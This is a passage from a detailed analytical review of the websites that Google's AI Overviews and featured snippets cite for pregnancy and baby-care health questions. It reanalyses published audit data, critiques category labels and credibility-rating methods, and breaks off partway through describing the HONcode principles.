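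Quora also explains why the Reference category falls from 3% of links in the ordinary results to 1% in AI Overviews. Hu and colleagues included this category because earlier research had found that Wikipedia was the most common source of featured snippets. But FortiGuard also files Quora, where anyone can answer questions, under Reference, and Quora supplied 58% of the Reference links in the ordinary results. Wikipedia made up about 0.4% of the links in both lists, so encyclopedias contributed almost nothing to the fall.

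### Health sites under other labels

Some of the most authoritative health sources in the data aren't labeled as health websites. The counts below are estimates from the rounded percentages Hu and colleagues published.

| Website | FortiGuard label | Overview links | Ordinary links |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS inform, Scotland's national health information service | Business | 27 | 73 |
| UT Southwestern Medical Center, a Texas hospital | Information Technology | 43 | 122 |
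| American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists | Education | 38 | 126 |
| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Government and Legal Organizations | 31 | 136 |
| US National Library of Medicine research databases | Government and Legal Organizations | 80 | 416 |

The labels for the Scottish service and the Texas hospital are plainly mistakes. NHS inform was one of the three most common "business" sites in both lists, alongside the nappy brand Pampers. The CDC's label is correct by FortiGuard's definition, since the CDC is a government agency, but anyone who reads the health share as the share of medical sources will overlook the CDC.

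Counting these five sources as health sites raises the health share to about 72% for overviews and 56% for ordinary results. The gap barely changes, from 15.8 points to 15.6, because the labels affect both lists about equally. Some of the less common domains, which the published table doesn't list, may also be mislabeled. On this evidence, though, the labels are more reliable for comparing the two lists than for judging how many medical sources each contains.

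A bigger problem is that the Health and Wellness category includes both businesses, such as Healthline, and public services, such as nhs.uk. Most of the sites under Society and Lifestyles are also commercial. Three of them, What to Expect, Parents and The Bump, supplied about 94% of the overview links in that category.

This matters for anyone who uses the Business and Shopping shares to judge how commercial the sources are. Excluding NHS inform, those two categories account for about 7% of the links in each list. Adding Healthline and the Society and Lifestyles sites brings the figure to roughly 24% for overviews and 19% for ordinary results. This count is rough because it leaves out any other commercial publishers labelled as health sites, but it suggests that overviews may cite commercial sites more often than ordinary results do.

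Actual shops are rare by any count. Amazon had about five of the 3,779 overview links and 42 of the 14,634 ordinary ones.

### How the type of question changes the sources

The mix of sources in overviews varied significantly with the type of question. Overviews for "when" questions had the largest share of business and shopping sites and the smallest share of health sites. For these questions, Hu and colleagues give ranges that cover overviews and featured snippets together, 10.8% to 22.7% for business and shopping and 45.5% to 63.1% for health. "When" questions produced 66 snippets, and 15 of 66 is 22.7%, so the overview figures must be 10.8% for business and shopping and 63.1% for health.

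Business and shopping sites supplied the smallest share of links for "why" questions, at most 1.5%. Only 51 questions were of this type, so the exact figure isn't very reliable, but it is much lower than the figure for "when" questions.

The subjects of the questions may explain this pattern, though Hu and colleagues didn't test this. Many "when" questions about babies concern milestones, such as when a baby can start eating cereal, and companies that sell nappies or baby food have good reason to publish guides to these milestones. "Why" questions are more likely to ask for the cause of a symptom, which hospitals and medical publishers write about.

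The 66% health share for overviews depends partly on the mix of question types in the sample. "When" questions had the lowest share, 63.1%, so no other mix of the six types could bring the overall figure below that. A different mix would also change the figure for ordinary results, so this minimum doesn't put a limit on the gap between the two.

Asking whether something was "safe" rather than "unsafe" made no significant difference to the categories of website that overviews or snippets drew on, but it did affect how often these features appeared.

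### Government and education sites

Grossman and colleagues also used category labels to find that AI Overviews are less likely than ordinary search results to include government and education sites, though their queries were general rather than specifically about health.

They labelled websites with Cloudflare's categories instead of FortiGuard's. They then compared the categories using the same regression that they used to study sites blocking Google-Extended. It compares sources within the same query, which is a stronger design than comparing overall shares because differences between queries can't produce the result.

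Cloudflare's Education category includes encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites, so Grossman and colleagues added a separate marker for domains ending in .edu. That marker identifies American universities well but misses most universities elsewhere, along with medical bodies such as the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, whose address ends in .org. The government label may also be too broad, because *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) lists government sites in the same Cloudflare category as politics and advocacy. Some of the "government" sites that overviews cite less often could therefore be campaign groups.

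The health data from Hu and colleagues show small differences in the same direction. Government sites made up 5.5% of overview links and 6.0% of ordinary links, while education sites made up 3.1% and 3.4%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Leaving out Reddit widens them, because the ordinary shares rise to 6.8% for government and 3.9% for education.

In the health data, overviews linked to government sites less often than ordinary results did only because they linked less often to research papers. The National Library of Medicine's databases of medical literature, which FortiGuard counts as government, supplied about 2.8% of the ordinary links and 2.1% of the overview links. All other government sites together made up 3.1% of the ordinary links and 3.4% of the overview links.

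## What featured snippets cite

A featured snippet quotes one web page, so the whole answer depends on that page. Hu and colleagues found that 67% of the snippets for questions about pregnancy and baby care came from health websites, almost the same share as for links in AI Overviews. They also found that business and shopping sites were significantly more common in snippets than in ordinary results, but largely because FortiGuard labelled a Scottish public health service as a business.

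### How Google picks a snippet

Google shows a featured snippet when its systems determine that a passage from a web page can answer the question. Google explains on a help page that the systems choose a passage from the search listings based on how well it answers the question and how helpful it is. Google's Pandu Nayak said that snippets generally come from the top-ranked results, according to Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM*.

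Google's *Featured snippets and your website* describes a featured snippet as an ordinary search result in reverse, with the extract first. Clicking the link normally takes the reader to the quoted passage. Website owners can't nominate a page for a snippet, but they can keep a page out by blocking extracts or allowing only very short ones.

Google applies some rules to featured snippets that it doesn't apply to ordinary results. Under the snippet policy on its help page, snippets shouldn't contradict well-established or expert consensus on medical topics. A page that breaks this rule can lose its snippet and keep its place in the ordinary results. In 2022, Google also announced an automated check for whether the words in large type above a snippet agree with other high-quality sources. Google didn't mention checking the rest of the passage in that announcement.

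A snippet can mislead even when the page it quotes is sound. In an example from Hu and colleagues, someone asks whether it is unsafe to eat brie when pregnant. The snippet advises avoiding mould-ripened soft cheeses, but the highlighted text names the cheeses and leaves out the words "should avoid". The highlighted text wasn't the most relevant part of the answer in 10.5% of snippets with highlighting, compared with 4.5% for overviews.

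Because a featured snippet relies on one source, an 8% share for business and shopping sites means that 8% of the answers come entirely from such a site. About 8% of the links in AI Overviews also went to these sites, but an overview can cite several sources. If an overview has three links, each with an independent 8% chance of going to a business or shopping site, about 22% of overviews will include at least one, but only about one in 2,000 will cite nothing else. Links in the same overview aren't independent, so overviews that cite only these sites are probably more common than that, but they should still be much rarer than snippets that do.

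### Earlier studies of snippet sources

Before AI Overviews existed, Wikipedia was by far the most common source of featured snippets in Polish searches. Strzelecki and Rutecka (2019), in *Featured Snippets Results in Google Web Search*, analysed 163,412 searches with a snippet. Wikipedia supplied 30% of the snippets, and the health site medonet.pl came second with 1.4%. An online pharmacy was also in the top ten.

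About 49% of the snippets came from the top-ranked page and 80% from the top three. Strzelecki and Rutecka concluded that the snippets' information was very likely to be correct because it came from highly ranked pages. But they didn't check the answers, and a high rank doesn't prove that a page is right.

*Direct Answers in Google Search Results* (Strzelecki and Rutecka, 2020) extended the work to 743,798 searches. Hu and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that Wikipedia was the main source.

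There is little evidence on health searches from this period. In *Dr. Google Will See You Now*, Scull (2020) examined the snippets and knowledge panels (the fact boxes Google shows beside some results) for the ten most common health searches of 2018. Hu and colleagues summarise the study as finding mostly reliable sources, such as the Mayo Clinic, but Scull's own summary is that the quality of the sources varied. Ten searches are too few to show how often snippets used poor sources.

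Wikipedia may also be less prominent for health than for other subjects. In *A Deeper Investigation of the Importance of Wikipedia Links*, Vincent and Hecht found that Wikipedia links appeared less often in results for medical searches than for other common searches. However, *Most Google People Also Ask Responses Are Wikipedia* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2024) reported that Wikipedia was the largest source for a related feature, Google's "People also ask" boxes, supplying 16% of the answers in 2024. Those data covered many subjects and leaned towards news.

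### Snippets about pregnancy and baby care

Hu and colleagues collected 490 snippets from 121 domains in April 2025. The table compares the snippets' FortiGuard labels with those of the links in overviews and ordinary results.

| FortiGuard label | Snippets | Share of snippets | Share of overview links | Share of ordinary links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Wellness | 329 | 67% | 66% | 50% |
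| Business | 47 | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Government and Legal Organizations | 28 | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Society and Lifestyles | 19 | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Education | 16 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Shopping | 12 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Reference | 6 | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Health sites make up a larger share of featured snippets than of ordinary results, and the difference is far larger than chance would normally produce (z of about 7.4). Reddit accounts for part of the gap, as it does for overviews, but z is still about 4.4 with Reddit excluded.

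Wikipedia supplied five of the 490 snippets, compared with nearly a third in the Polish data. The studies differ in language, date and subject, but subject is probably the main reason for the gap, since the Polish searches covered topics ranging from cooking to entertainment.

### Whether snippets favour businesses and shops

Business and shopping sites supplied 59 of the 490 snippets (12.0%) and 1,157 of the 14,634 ordinary links (7.9%). A two-proportion test gives a z of 3.3, which matches the significance level Hu and colleagues report. They call the higher share among snippets their most concerning finding about sources, because commercial interests could affect the advice.

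But the most common "business" among the snippets is NHS inform, the mislabelled Scottish health service, with about 15 of the 47. The most common "shopping" site is Vickery Pediatrics, a children's medical practice, with four of the 12. Hu and colleagues didn't correct these labels. Recalculating the shares from their published counts gives a different result:

| Sites counted as business or shopping | Snippets | Ordinary links | z |
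|---|---|---|---|
| All sites with those labels | 59 (12.0%) | 1,157 (7.9%) | 3.3 |
| Without NHS inform | 44 (9.0%) | 1,084 (7.4%) | 1.3 |
| Without NHS inform and Vickery Pediatrics | 40 (8.2%) | 1,084 (7.4%) | 0.6 |

Researchers usually call a difference significant when z is above about 2, so correcting the label of NHS inform is enough to make this difference non-significant. Without Reddit links, the corrected share for the ordinary results is 8.4%, slightly higher than the 8.2% for snippets.

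The recount is incomplete because the published table names only the three most common domains under each label. Vickery Pediatrics isn't among the top three shopping sites in the ordinary results, so it could have from zero to about 20 links there. Removing 20 would raise z only to 0.7.

Other labelling errors could push the result the other way. FortiGuard classes huckleberrycare.com, the source of 11 snippets, as a personal website or blog, but it belongs to a company with a baby sleep app. Counting it as a business raises the business share of snippets to 10.4% and gives a z between about 1.5 and 2.5, depending on how many ordinary links the site has. Snippets may therefore come from commercial sites somewhat more often than ordinary results do, but the data don't establish this.

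All these z values are probably also too high, because roughly 180 of the 490 snippets came from the reworded questions, where the same page could count up to three times.

The ordinary links also come from all 1,508 results pages, including those without a snippet. "When" questions, which had the highest rate of snippets, produced 15 of the 59 business and shopping snippets. A fairer test would compare each snippet with the ordinary results on the same page.

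In January 2020, Google stopped repeating the page quoted in a featured snippet among the ordinary results on the first page, according to Millennial Eye, a magazine for eye doctors. A snippet can therefore remove a good page from the results that researchers compare it with. The effect on the overall figures is small, since adding all 490 quoted pages back to the ordinary results would raise their business and shopping share from 7.9% to 8.0%.

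FortiGuard's label for NHS inform also makes it harder to see how often snippets quote British public health services. Together, nhs.uk and NHS inform supplied about 13% of the snippets, compared with 8% of the overview links and 6% of the ordinary links, even though the team searched from New York.

Commercial publishers are common in snippets as well. Healthline supplied about 47 snippets, nearly as many as nhs.uk. By the same rough count, the share of commercial sites is 22% for snippets, 24% for overviews and 19% for ordinary results.

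### When a snippet and an overview disagree

Hu and colleagues found that the featured snippet and the AI Overview were inconsistent with each other on 32.3% of the 322 results pages that had both. The figure rose to 40.7% when they compared only the highlighted text, which might be all a hurried reader looks at.

For the question "is it unsafe for me to eat feta when pregnant?", the overview described feta as potentially unsafe, while the snippet listed it among safe dairy foods. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. Both answers could be right for different kinds of feta, but a reader who sees only the snippet could miss the risk.

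Only 1.8% of the pages had direct contradictions like this. Another 18.7% had different numbers, such as the age at which a baby can start eating cereal, and 11.8% had other mismatches, such as different conditions or levels of risk. Different numbers were especially common for "when" questions, where 57.4% of the pairs didn't match.

Some of these disagreements are mild. On baby cereal, the overview said that most babies can start at around six months. The snippet said that by seven or eight months a child can eat various foods, including infant cereals. Both statements can be true, but a parent could infer a different starting age from each.

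The team didn't check which answers were correct, so the disagreement rate isn't an error rate for either feature. They also didn't test whether snippets from commercial sites disagreed with overviews more often than snippets from hospitals did.

### How snippets affect readers

People tend to trust snippets, including wrong ones. *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022) tested this with 96 people in the UK. Each participant answered four medical questions, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag, before and after seeing a page of search results. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of medical studies.

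Every participant saw one page with ten ordinary results and three pages with a snippet above nine ordinary results. One snippet was correct, one was incorrect, and one contradicted the participant's original answer.

| Results page | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|
| No snippet | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Incorrect snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% |
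| Snippet contradicting the participant | 60.4% | 54.2% |

An incorrect snippet roughly halved the number of people with the right answer. Participants also became more confident after seeing the results, whether or not the snippet was correct.

The published significance tests overstate how certain these changes are. The test values match the data only if each person counts ten times, once for every search result they rated. When each person counts once, the effect of incorrect snippets remains highly significant (p below 0.001), and the effect of correct ones is weaker but significant (p of about 0.03). The changes on the other two pages could easily be due to chance.

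Participants rated the credibility of snippets at an average of 7.8 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.5 for the top ordinary result on the page without a snippet. They rated incorrect snippets (8.5) higher than correct ones (6.8). The snippets did not clearly affect how accurately people judged the other results.

It is less clear whether readers take a snippet's source into account. Bink and colleagues report that people gave higher ratings to results from credible websites, whether or not the information was correct. But the researchers classified websites as credible or non-credible using the participants' own average ratings, so the two groups were bound to differ.

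The experiment probably exaggerates how much snippets influence people in ordinary searches, because the researchers chose questions that most people were unsure about, and participants couldn't open any of the pages to check an answer. The experiment also predates AI Overviews, so it can't show what people do when an overview and a snippet disagree.

### Whether AI Overviews are replacing snippets

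Snippets became much less common as overviews spread in 2025. *Goodbye, Featured Snippets* (Law, 2025) reports data from the search-marketing company Ahrefs on a million American results pages. Between January and June, the share with a snippet fell from 15.4% to 5.5%, while the share with an overview rose from 3.9% to 27.4%.

Law found a correlation of −0.9 between the two trends and concluded that overviews have very likely taken over from snippets. The correlation is weak evidence, since any two features that moved steadily in opposite directions over six months would be similarly correlated. Google was also changing other parts of the page, and adverts and shopping boxes became less than half as common over the same period.

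The health data from Hu and colleagues are better evidence because they show which features appeared together. Snippets appeared on 322 of the 1,272 pages with a visible overview (25%) and on 168 of the 236 pages without one (71%). Differences between the questions could explain some of this gap, but we would also expect a gap like this if Google often used snippets as an alternative to overviews.

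Featured snippets and AI Overviews seem to have appeared together more often in the past. In the team's September 2024 test of 528 other searches, snippets appeared on more than 71% of the pages and overviews on more than 90%, so at least 61% of the pages had both, compared with 21% in April 2025. The two tests used different searches, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Search Engine Land's *AI Overviews vs. featured snippets*, a 2026 guide for website owners, says snippets haven't disappeared. It also reports that overviews fell from nearly 25% of all searches in mid-2025 to around 16% that November, but it gives no matching figures to show whether snippets recovered. The September 2026 data from Agnoli and colleagues cover only overviews and ordinary results, so they can't show how many snippets remain on health searches.

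## Rating the credibility of whole websites

To compare the quality of sources, researchers need a credibility rating, which is a score or tier for how trustworthy a site is. A category label only describes a site's subject. For example, FortiGuard's Health and Wellness label covers both the NHS and Healthline, which Hu and colleagues say carries unreliable, AI-generated articles.

Four audits have rated whole websites, with conflicting results. Hu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite more credible sites than the ordinary results do. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found that AI Overviews cite less credible sites across a wide range of topics, and Grossman and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction for searches about politicians. The results depend heavily on how each team treated social media platforms and websites without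 a rating.

### Sorting websites into tiers by hand

Hu and colleagues rated the 144 websites that appeared most often in their results for pregnancy and baby care questions. Two of the researchers sorted the sites into three tiers and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

| Tier | Websites in it |
|---|---|
| High | Government and international health bodies, hospitals and clinics, medical associations, peer-reviewed publications |
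| Medium | Commercial health media, healthcare service providers, general commercial media, non-profits, reference sites such as Wikipedia |
| Low | Online shops, including health shops, and social media platforms |

Low-credibility sites made up 9% of the sources for featured snippets, 17% for AI Overviews and 35% for ordinary results. Low- and medium-credibility sites together made up nearly half of the citations in both snippets and overviews, so medium-credibility sites alone accounted for roughly 40% in snippets and 30% in overviews.

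These tiers rate publishers by type, not by what they publish. A medical charity ranks below a private clinic, even if the clinic is promoting its own treatments. Wikipedia shares a tier with parenting magazines. A hospital's YouTube video is in the bottom tier, like everything else on the platform.

The rule for social media affects the comparison most. Reddit and YouTube supplied about 2,155 of the 14,634 ordinary links and fewer than 60 of the 3,779 overview links. If the published percentages are shares of links, leaving out both platforms would close more than half of the gap between ordinary results and overviews. The figure would fall from 35% to at most 23% for ordinary results, and from 17% to about 15% for overviews.

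The paper's wording suggests that the percentages count links, but 17% is surprisingly high. According to FortiGuard's labels, shops, message boards, video sites and social networks supplied at most about 130 of the overview links, or 3%. Either the researchers also put many companies that sell baby products in the low tier, or the percentages count each website once, however often Google cites it.

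The method also leaves out about 90% of the websites. Most of those had only a few links each, but an obscure site selling a miracle remedy is more likely to be among them than among the 144. The team published agreement statistics for its other hand-coded measures but not for the tiers, so it's unclear how often a second pair of researchers would sort the sites the same way.

### How the PC1 score works

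Xu and colleagues used existing website scores from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023). Lin, Lasser and colleagues created the scores for research on misinformation. They wanted to find out whether organisations that rate news sites agree with each other and, if so, to combine their ratings.

| Source of ratings | Websites rated | What it rates |
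|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites | 8,178 | Credibility and transparency |
| Lists compiled by Lasser's team | 4,767 | Accuracy, transparency and reliability |
| Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rating site | 3,216 | Factual accuracy and political bias |
| Iffy index | 1,388 | Lists unreliable sites only |
| Ad Fontes Media, a media-rating company | 283 | Reliability and political bias |
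| Eight professional fact-checkers | 60 | How much they trust each site |

Lin and colleagues first converted every rating to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Some sources rate several qualities, so the six sources produced 16 sets of ratings, covering 11,520 websites in total.

Most websites were missing from most of the lists, so the team used a machine-learning method to estimate the missing ratings from the existing ones. For example, if a site had a poor rating from Media Bias/Fact Check and none from the fact-checkers, the model would estimate the fact-checkers' rating based on how they had rated similar sites. More than 99% of the fact-checkers' ratings in the final data are estimates.

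The last step was principal component analysis, which condenses many related measurements into a few. The first component is a weighted sum of a website's ratings:

PC1 = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₆r₁₆

The r values are the site's ratings, and the w values are weights that are the same for every site. The method chooses the weights that spread the websites' scores as widely as possible while keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. Rating sets that rise and fall together get large weights, and one that didn't move with any of the others would get a small weight. This single score captured 68% of the variation in the 16 rating sets.

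On the resulting scale, Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, the Guardian 0.75, Fox News 0.53 and Natural News, a site known for health misinformation, 0.00. The published scores leave out NewsGuard's ratings, which are proprietary, but Lin and colleagues report that including them makes little difference.

The correlations between the original ratings ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the raters broadly agree about which news sites are better. But they aren't fully independent, because the Iffy index takes its list from Media Bias/Fact Check's low-credibility ratings. Iffy also treats unlisted sites as reliable, so the conspiracy site whatdoesitmean.com gets a perfect mark from Iffy but a PC1 score of only 0.15. Combining several sources reduces the effect of one bad rating, but it can't remove a bias that all the raters share.

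### What a news score can say about health websites

PC1 can identify some notorious sources of bad health advice. Health Nut News scores 0.15, and citing it or Natural News would lower an overview's average. PC1 is much less suited to comparing a hospital with a health agency or a medical publisher.

The underlying ratings measure journalistic standards. NewsGuard's nine criteria include whether a site corrects its mistakes and separates news from opinion, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. Several of the 16 rating sets also reward political balance. These criteria don't measure whether medical advice is correct, such as the temperature at which a hospital's page on infant fever says to call a doctor.

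The measures differ on Healthline. Hu and colleagues put commercial health media in their middle tier, but they note that Healthline counts as a high-quality site in the ratings by Lin and colleagues. Google cites Healthline often, so an audit's verdict on AI Overviews could depend on which rating it used.

Social media platforms are another problem. Lin and colleagues excluded YouTube, Facebook and ten other sites from their analysis because people don't usually consider them news sites. But their published file still gives Facebook a score, which Xu and colleagues used. Nearly everything on Facebook gets 0.407, whether a children's hospital or an anti-vaccine group posted it.

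Lin and colleagues acknowledge that rating a whole domain treats all of its pages as equally good, which is rarely true. They accept the imprecision because checking each page by hand would take far too long.

### The audit by Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues collected trending American searches from all 19 Google Trends categories every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026. An automated Chrome browser in Northern Virginia typed each search into Google, starting fresh each time so that earlier searches couldn't influence the results.

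The team ran 55,393 searches and found 7,583 AI Overviews with 61,212 links. Many searches trended for several days, so only 32,608 were distinct. Giving each distinct search equal weight barely changed the average credibility of the cited sites, from 0.732 to 0.730.

The researchers looked up a PC1 score for every link, checking first under that section of the website, then under the exact web address, and then under the main domain. A link to the English Wikipedia therefore gets the score for wikipedia.org.

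| Links with a score | Cited by AI Overviews | Everything on the first page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 0.732 | 0.611 | +0.122 |
| Health | 0.737 | 0.645 | +0.091 |

The published differences come from unrounded scores. Overviews had the higher average score in all 19 categories, and the difference was statistically significant in 16 of them, including health. On the PC1 scale, the health difference is a little smaller than the one between the Guardian and the New York Times.

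The health figures come from only 74 overviews, with 509 scored links in the overviews and 1,426 on the first pages of search results. Even so, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If health scores vary about as much as the rest, the gap is around 9 standard errors. Links on the same page aren't independent, but cutting the effective sample to a tenth to allow for this still leaves a gap of about 2.9 standard errors.

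It is less clear that the result applies to ordinary health questions. The searches were trending ones, so many were probably about health news, where a news rating makes more sense. A parent asking about reflux would see more hospital and parenting sites.

Across all topics, cited links from websites missing from the first page of search results had an average credibility score of 0.757, compared with 0.724 for those from websites that were on it. Google therefore doesn't seem to pick less credible publishers when it cites websites that aren't on the first page.

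### How the number of results changes the comparison

The first-page average includes all of the roughly 32 links on each page, but people pay more attention to the top ones. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the first few links, averaging their scores within each search.

| First-page links included | AI Overviews | First-page links | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
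| First 3 | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First 5 | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First 10 | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

The overview average changes slightly because each row includes only searches with at least one scored link on both sides.

The top three search results were more credible than the overview's sources, and the top five were about as credible. Overviews had a clear advantage only over the full first page of results. Weighting links by position produced the same pattern. When each link counted half as much as the one above it, the first-page results scored 0.016 higher than overviews. When each counted 80% as much, overviews scored 0.021 higher.

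All of these differences are statistically significant, but Xu and colleagues describe every one except the full-page difference as small or negligible. By this measure, the overview's sources are more credible than what someone would find by clicking anywhere on the page, but no more credible than the top few results. The team didn't publish this breakdown for health searches.

### How websites without a score could change the result

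Across all topics, 60% of the cited links and 49% of the first-page links had a PC1 score. Xu and colleagues left out the rest. The comparison would be misleading if the unscored websites in one group were more credible than those in the other.

Suppose an overview cites ten pages, and the six that have credibility scores average 0.74. The same search page has ten ordinary results, and the five with scores average 0.64, so the overview appears to be ahead by 0.10. The table shows what would happen to that gap if the unscored links could be scored and the four in the overview averaged 0.60.

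| Missing ordinary results | Their average | All overview links | All ordinary results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those missing from the overview | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 | +0.06 |
| Mostly hospitals and health agencies | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.77 | −0.09 |
| Mostly forum posts | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.42 | +0.26 |

The gap shrinks in the first case, reverses in the second and more than doubles in the third, although the known scores never change.

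The same calculation applies to the real health data, where 61% of the 839 links cited in AI Overviews and 52% of the 2,729 links on the first page of search results had scores. If the unscored overview links averaged 0.60, the unscored first-page links would have to average more than about 0.72 for first-page links to have the higher average overall.

Xu and colleagues say that social platforms and companies' own websites account for most of the unscored links across all topics. If that were also true for health, scoring them would probably not favour the first-page results. But social and video platforms supplied only 27% of the first-page health links, or about 728, so even if all of those were unscored, at least 44% of the 1,303 unscored links went to other kinds of website. These could include hospitals and clinics, but nobody has published a count.

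Larger lists could reduce the problem. Science Feedback, an organisation that checks scientific claims, has released combined ratings for more than 24,000 domains and, for another list of over 700,000, ratings predicted from the links between sites. However, Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* gives the highest possible mark to all 892 university domains it takes from a world ranking. That is reasonable for telling universities from hoax sites, but the identical marks cannot show which university has better advice on feeding a baby.

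### Audits that used Media Bias/Fact Check

Aral and colleagues ran 11,372 English-language searches, most of them from public collections of real questions. They collected results for seven countries in late 2024 and again in 2025, and for another 236 countries in late 2025. A commercial service returned about 2.8 million results pages in all.

Aral and colleagues rated the sources with Media Bias/Fact Check, which places media sites in high, medium and low credibility tiers. Its rating for factual reporting is based on a site's failed fact checks (40%), quality of sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). The researchers merged the medium and low tiers into one, which they called "low credibility". They found that AI Overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sources and significantly fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary search results did.

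The comparison leaves out about four-fifths of the domains, because Media Bias/Fact Check had ratings for only 18.7% of those in overviews and 20.8% of those in the ordinary results. With so many results pages, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

Combining the medium and low tiers may make the result sound worse than it is. Medium-rated sites are inconsistent in their accuracy or not open enough about themselves, while low-rated sites are questionable or promote conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. In the combined figure, an increase in medium-rated newspapers would look the same as an increase in conspiracy sites.

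Grossman and colleagues used the same ratings but reported the low tier separately. They studied three kinds of high-stakes query (debate questions, politicians and trending topics) and published credibility figures for the queries about politicians. They asked Google what each member of the US Congress and each runner-up was known for. The ratings covered about half of the sources.

| Searches about politicians | Medium or low credibility | Low credibility only |
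|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 11.4% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary results | 10.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemini with web search | 15.0% | 0.6% |

Nearly all the "questionable" sources were in the medium tier. The same may be true of the sources Aral and colleagues call low credibility, though their searches covered many more subjects.

Grossman and colleagues conclude that AI search relies on less credible sources for these queries. The difference is fairly large for Gemini but only 0.8 percentage points for AI Overviews. Their query and source counts suggest about 4,000 rated links on each side of the comparison, which would give a z-score of around 1.2, so the difference for AI Overviews could easily be due to chance.

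They also found that overviews about politicians cited government sites such as congress.gov less often, and the New York Times, Politico and AP News more often. A rating system for news sites isn't designed to measure whether this change makes the sources better or worse. The same problem would arise if an overview cited a newspaper's health section instead of a health agency.

### Why Xu's and Aral's teams disagree

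Xu and colleagues respond directly to the finding by Aral and colleagues, arguing that broad tiers hide differences between the websites within them. A careful news organisation and a partisan one can fall into the same tier but get different scores on a continuous measure such as PC1.

That is a fair criticism of tiers, but it doesn't explain why the two teams got opposite results. Xu and colleagues also tested their own data with Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality ratings, which have only a few levels, and Overviews still scored higher, by 0.106. If coarse ratings had caused the earlier result, this test should have produced a result closer to it.

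The test was one of three the team ran with other measures. Each included only websites with both a PC1 score and a score on the other measure.

| Other measure | Difference on that measure | Difference on PC1, same websites |
|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check factuality | +0.106 | +0.133 |
| Lasser's compiled lists | +0.013 | +0.008 |
| Burdisso's reliability score, based on links between news sites | −0.007 | +0.005 |

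Positive numbers favour AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues stress that the first two measures aren't independent confirmation, because PC1 was built partly from their ratings. The third measure is independent, but its difference is small and not statistically significant.

In the last column, which includes only websites on Lasser's lists or in Burdisso's data, the advantage for overviews nearly vanishes, even on PC1. The average for first-page links rises from about 0.61 to 0.83 with Lasser's lists and to 0.79 with Burdisso's data, so many low-scoring links must have dropped out. These were probably links to platforms such as Facebook, which supply a large share of first-page links and don't belong on a list of news sites. Xu and colleagues don't break the samples down this way, but they do say that overviews are more credible partly because they cite such platforms less.

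The two teams also compared overviews with different sets of ordinary results. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, while Aral and colleagues used a commercial service that had given Grossman and colleagues about nine results per page. When Xu's team used only the first ten links, the advantage for overviews fell from 0.110 to 0.034.

Overviews and ordinary results therefore seem to cite news and media sites of similar quality, though social media is far more common lower down the page. When the difference is this small, other features of a study can determine which scores higher. Half of the searches by Xu's team were about sport, while Aral's team used general questions from many countries. The audits also took place months apart, and Google may have changed how it chooses sources in between.

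We can't conclude much about health from either result, because Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews and Aral and colleagues didn't separate credibility by topic. Aral and colleagues' collection does include 808 health searches and 74 about Covid, and they say they are releasing the data, so other researchers could make the comparison for health. To get a useful answer, those researchers would need a credibility rating that covers hospitals and health agencies.

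## Checking the credibility of individual pages

Agnoli and colleagues checked individual pages instead of rating whole websites, looking for features such as a named author, references and a date. Across 3,103 health questions, the pages that AI Overviews cited did slightly worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six checks.

Hu and colleagues found that overviews cited more credible sources than ordinary search results did, as did Xu and colleagues. The number of links each team counted probably does more to explain why these findings conflict with those of studies that rated whole websites than the decision to check individual pages does.

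### The JAMA benchmarks

William Silberg, George Lundberg and Robert Musacchio proposed four checks for online medical information in a 1997 editorial in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. Each check is a yes-or-no question, so a page scores from 0 to 4. The second column below follows the description in *Readability of Online Patient Education Materials for Myopia Management*. The third shows what the software Agnoli's team wrote looked for.

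| Benchmark | What the page should give | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Authors and contributors, with their credentials and affiliations | A named author, contributor or medical reviewer with credentials, or a page from a trusted organisation |
| Attribution | References and copyright information | A reference section, a numbered citation link, or two different external links in the text |
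| Disclosure | Ownership, sponsorship, advertising and funding | A disclosure statement or a link to a named policy |
| Currency | The dates of posting and of the last update | A visible date |

The trusted organisations are the 476 linked from MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's health site for the public. The software's rules are looser than the original benchmarks. For example, one date is enough to pass currency, and an article could pass attribution by linking to two shops that sell supplements.

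### HONcode

The Health On the Net Foundation, a Swiss non-profit, introduced HONcode in 1996 as a code of conduct for health websites. It has eight principles:

| Principle | What it asks of a website |
|---|---|
| Authority | Give the qualifications of the people behind medical advice |
| Complementarity | Support the relationship between patient and doctor without replacing it |
| Privacy | Protect visitors' personal data |
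| Attribution | Cite sources and date the pages |
| Justifiability | Back up claims about treatments with balanced evidence |
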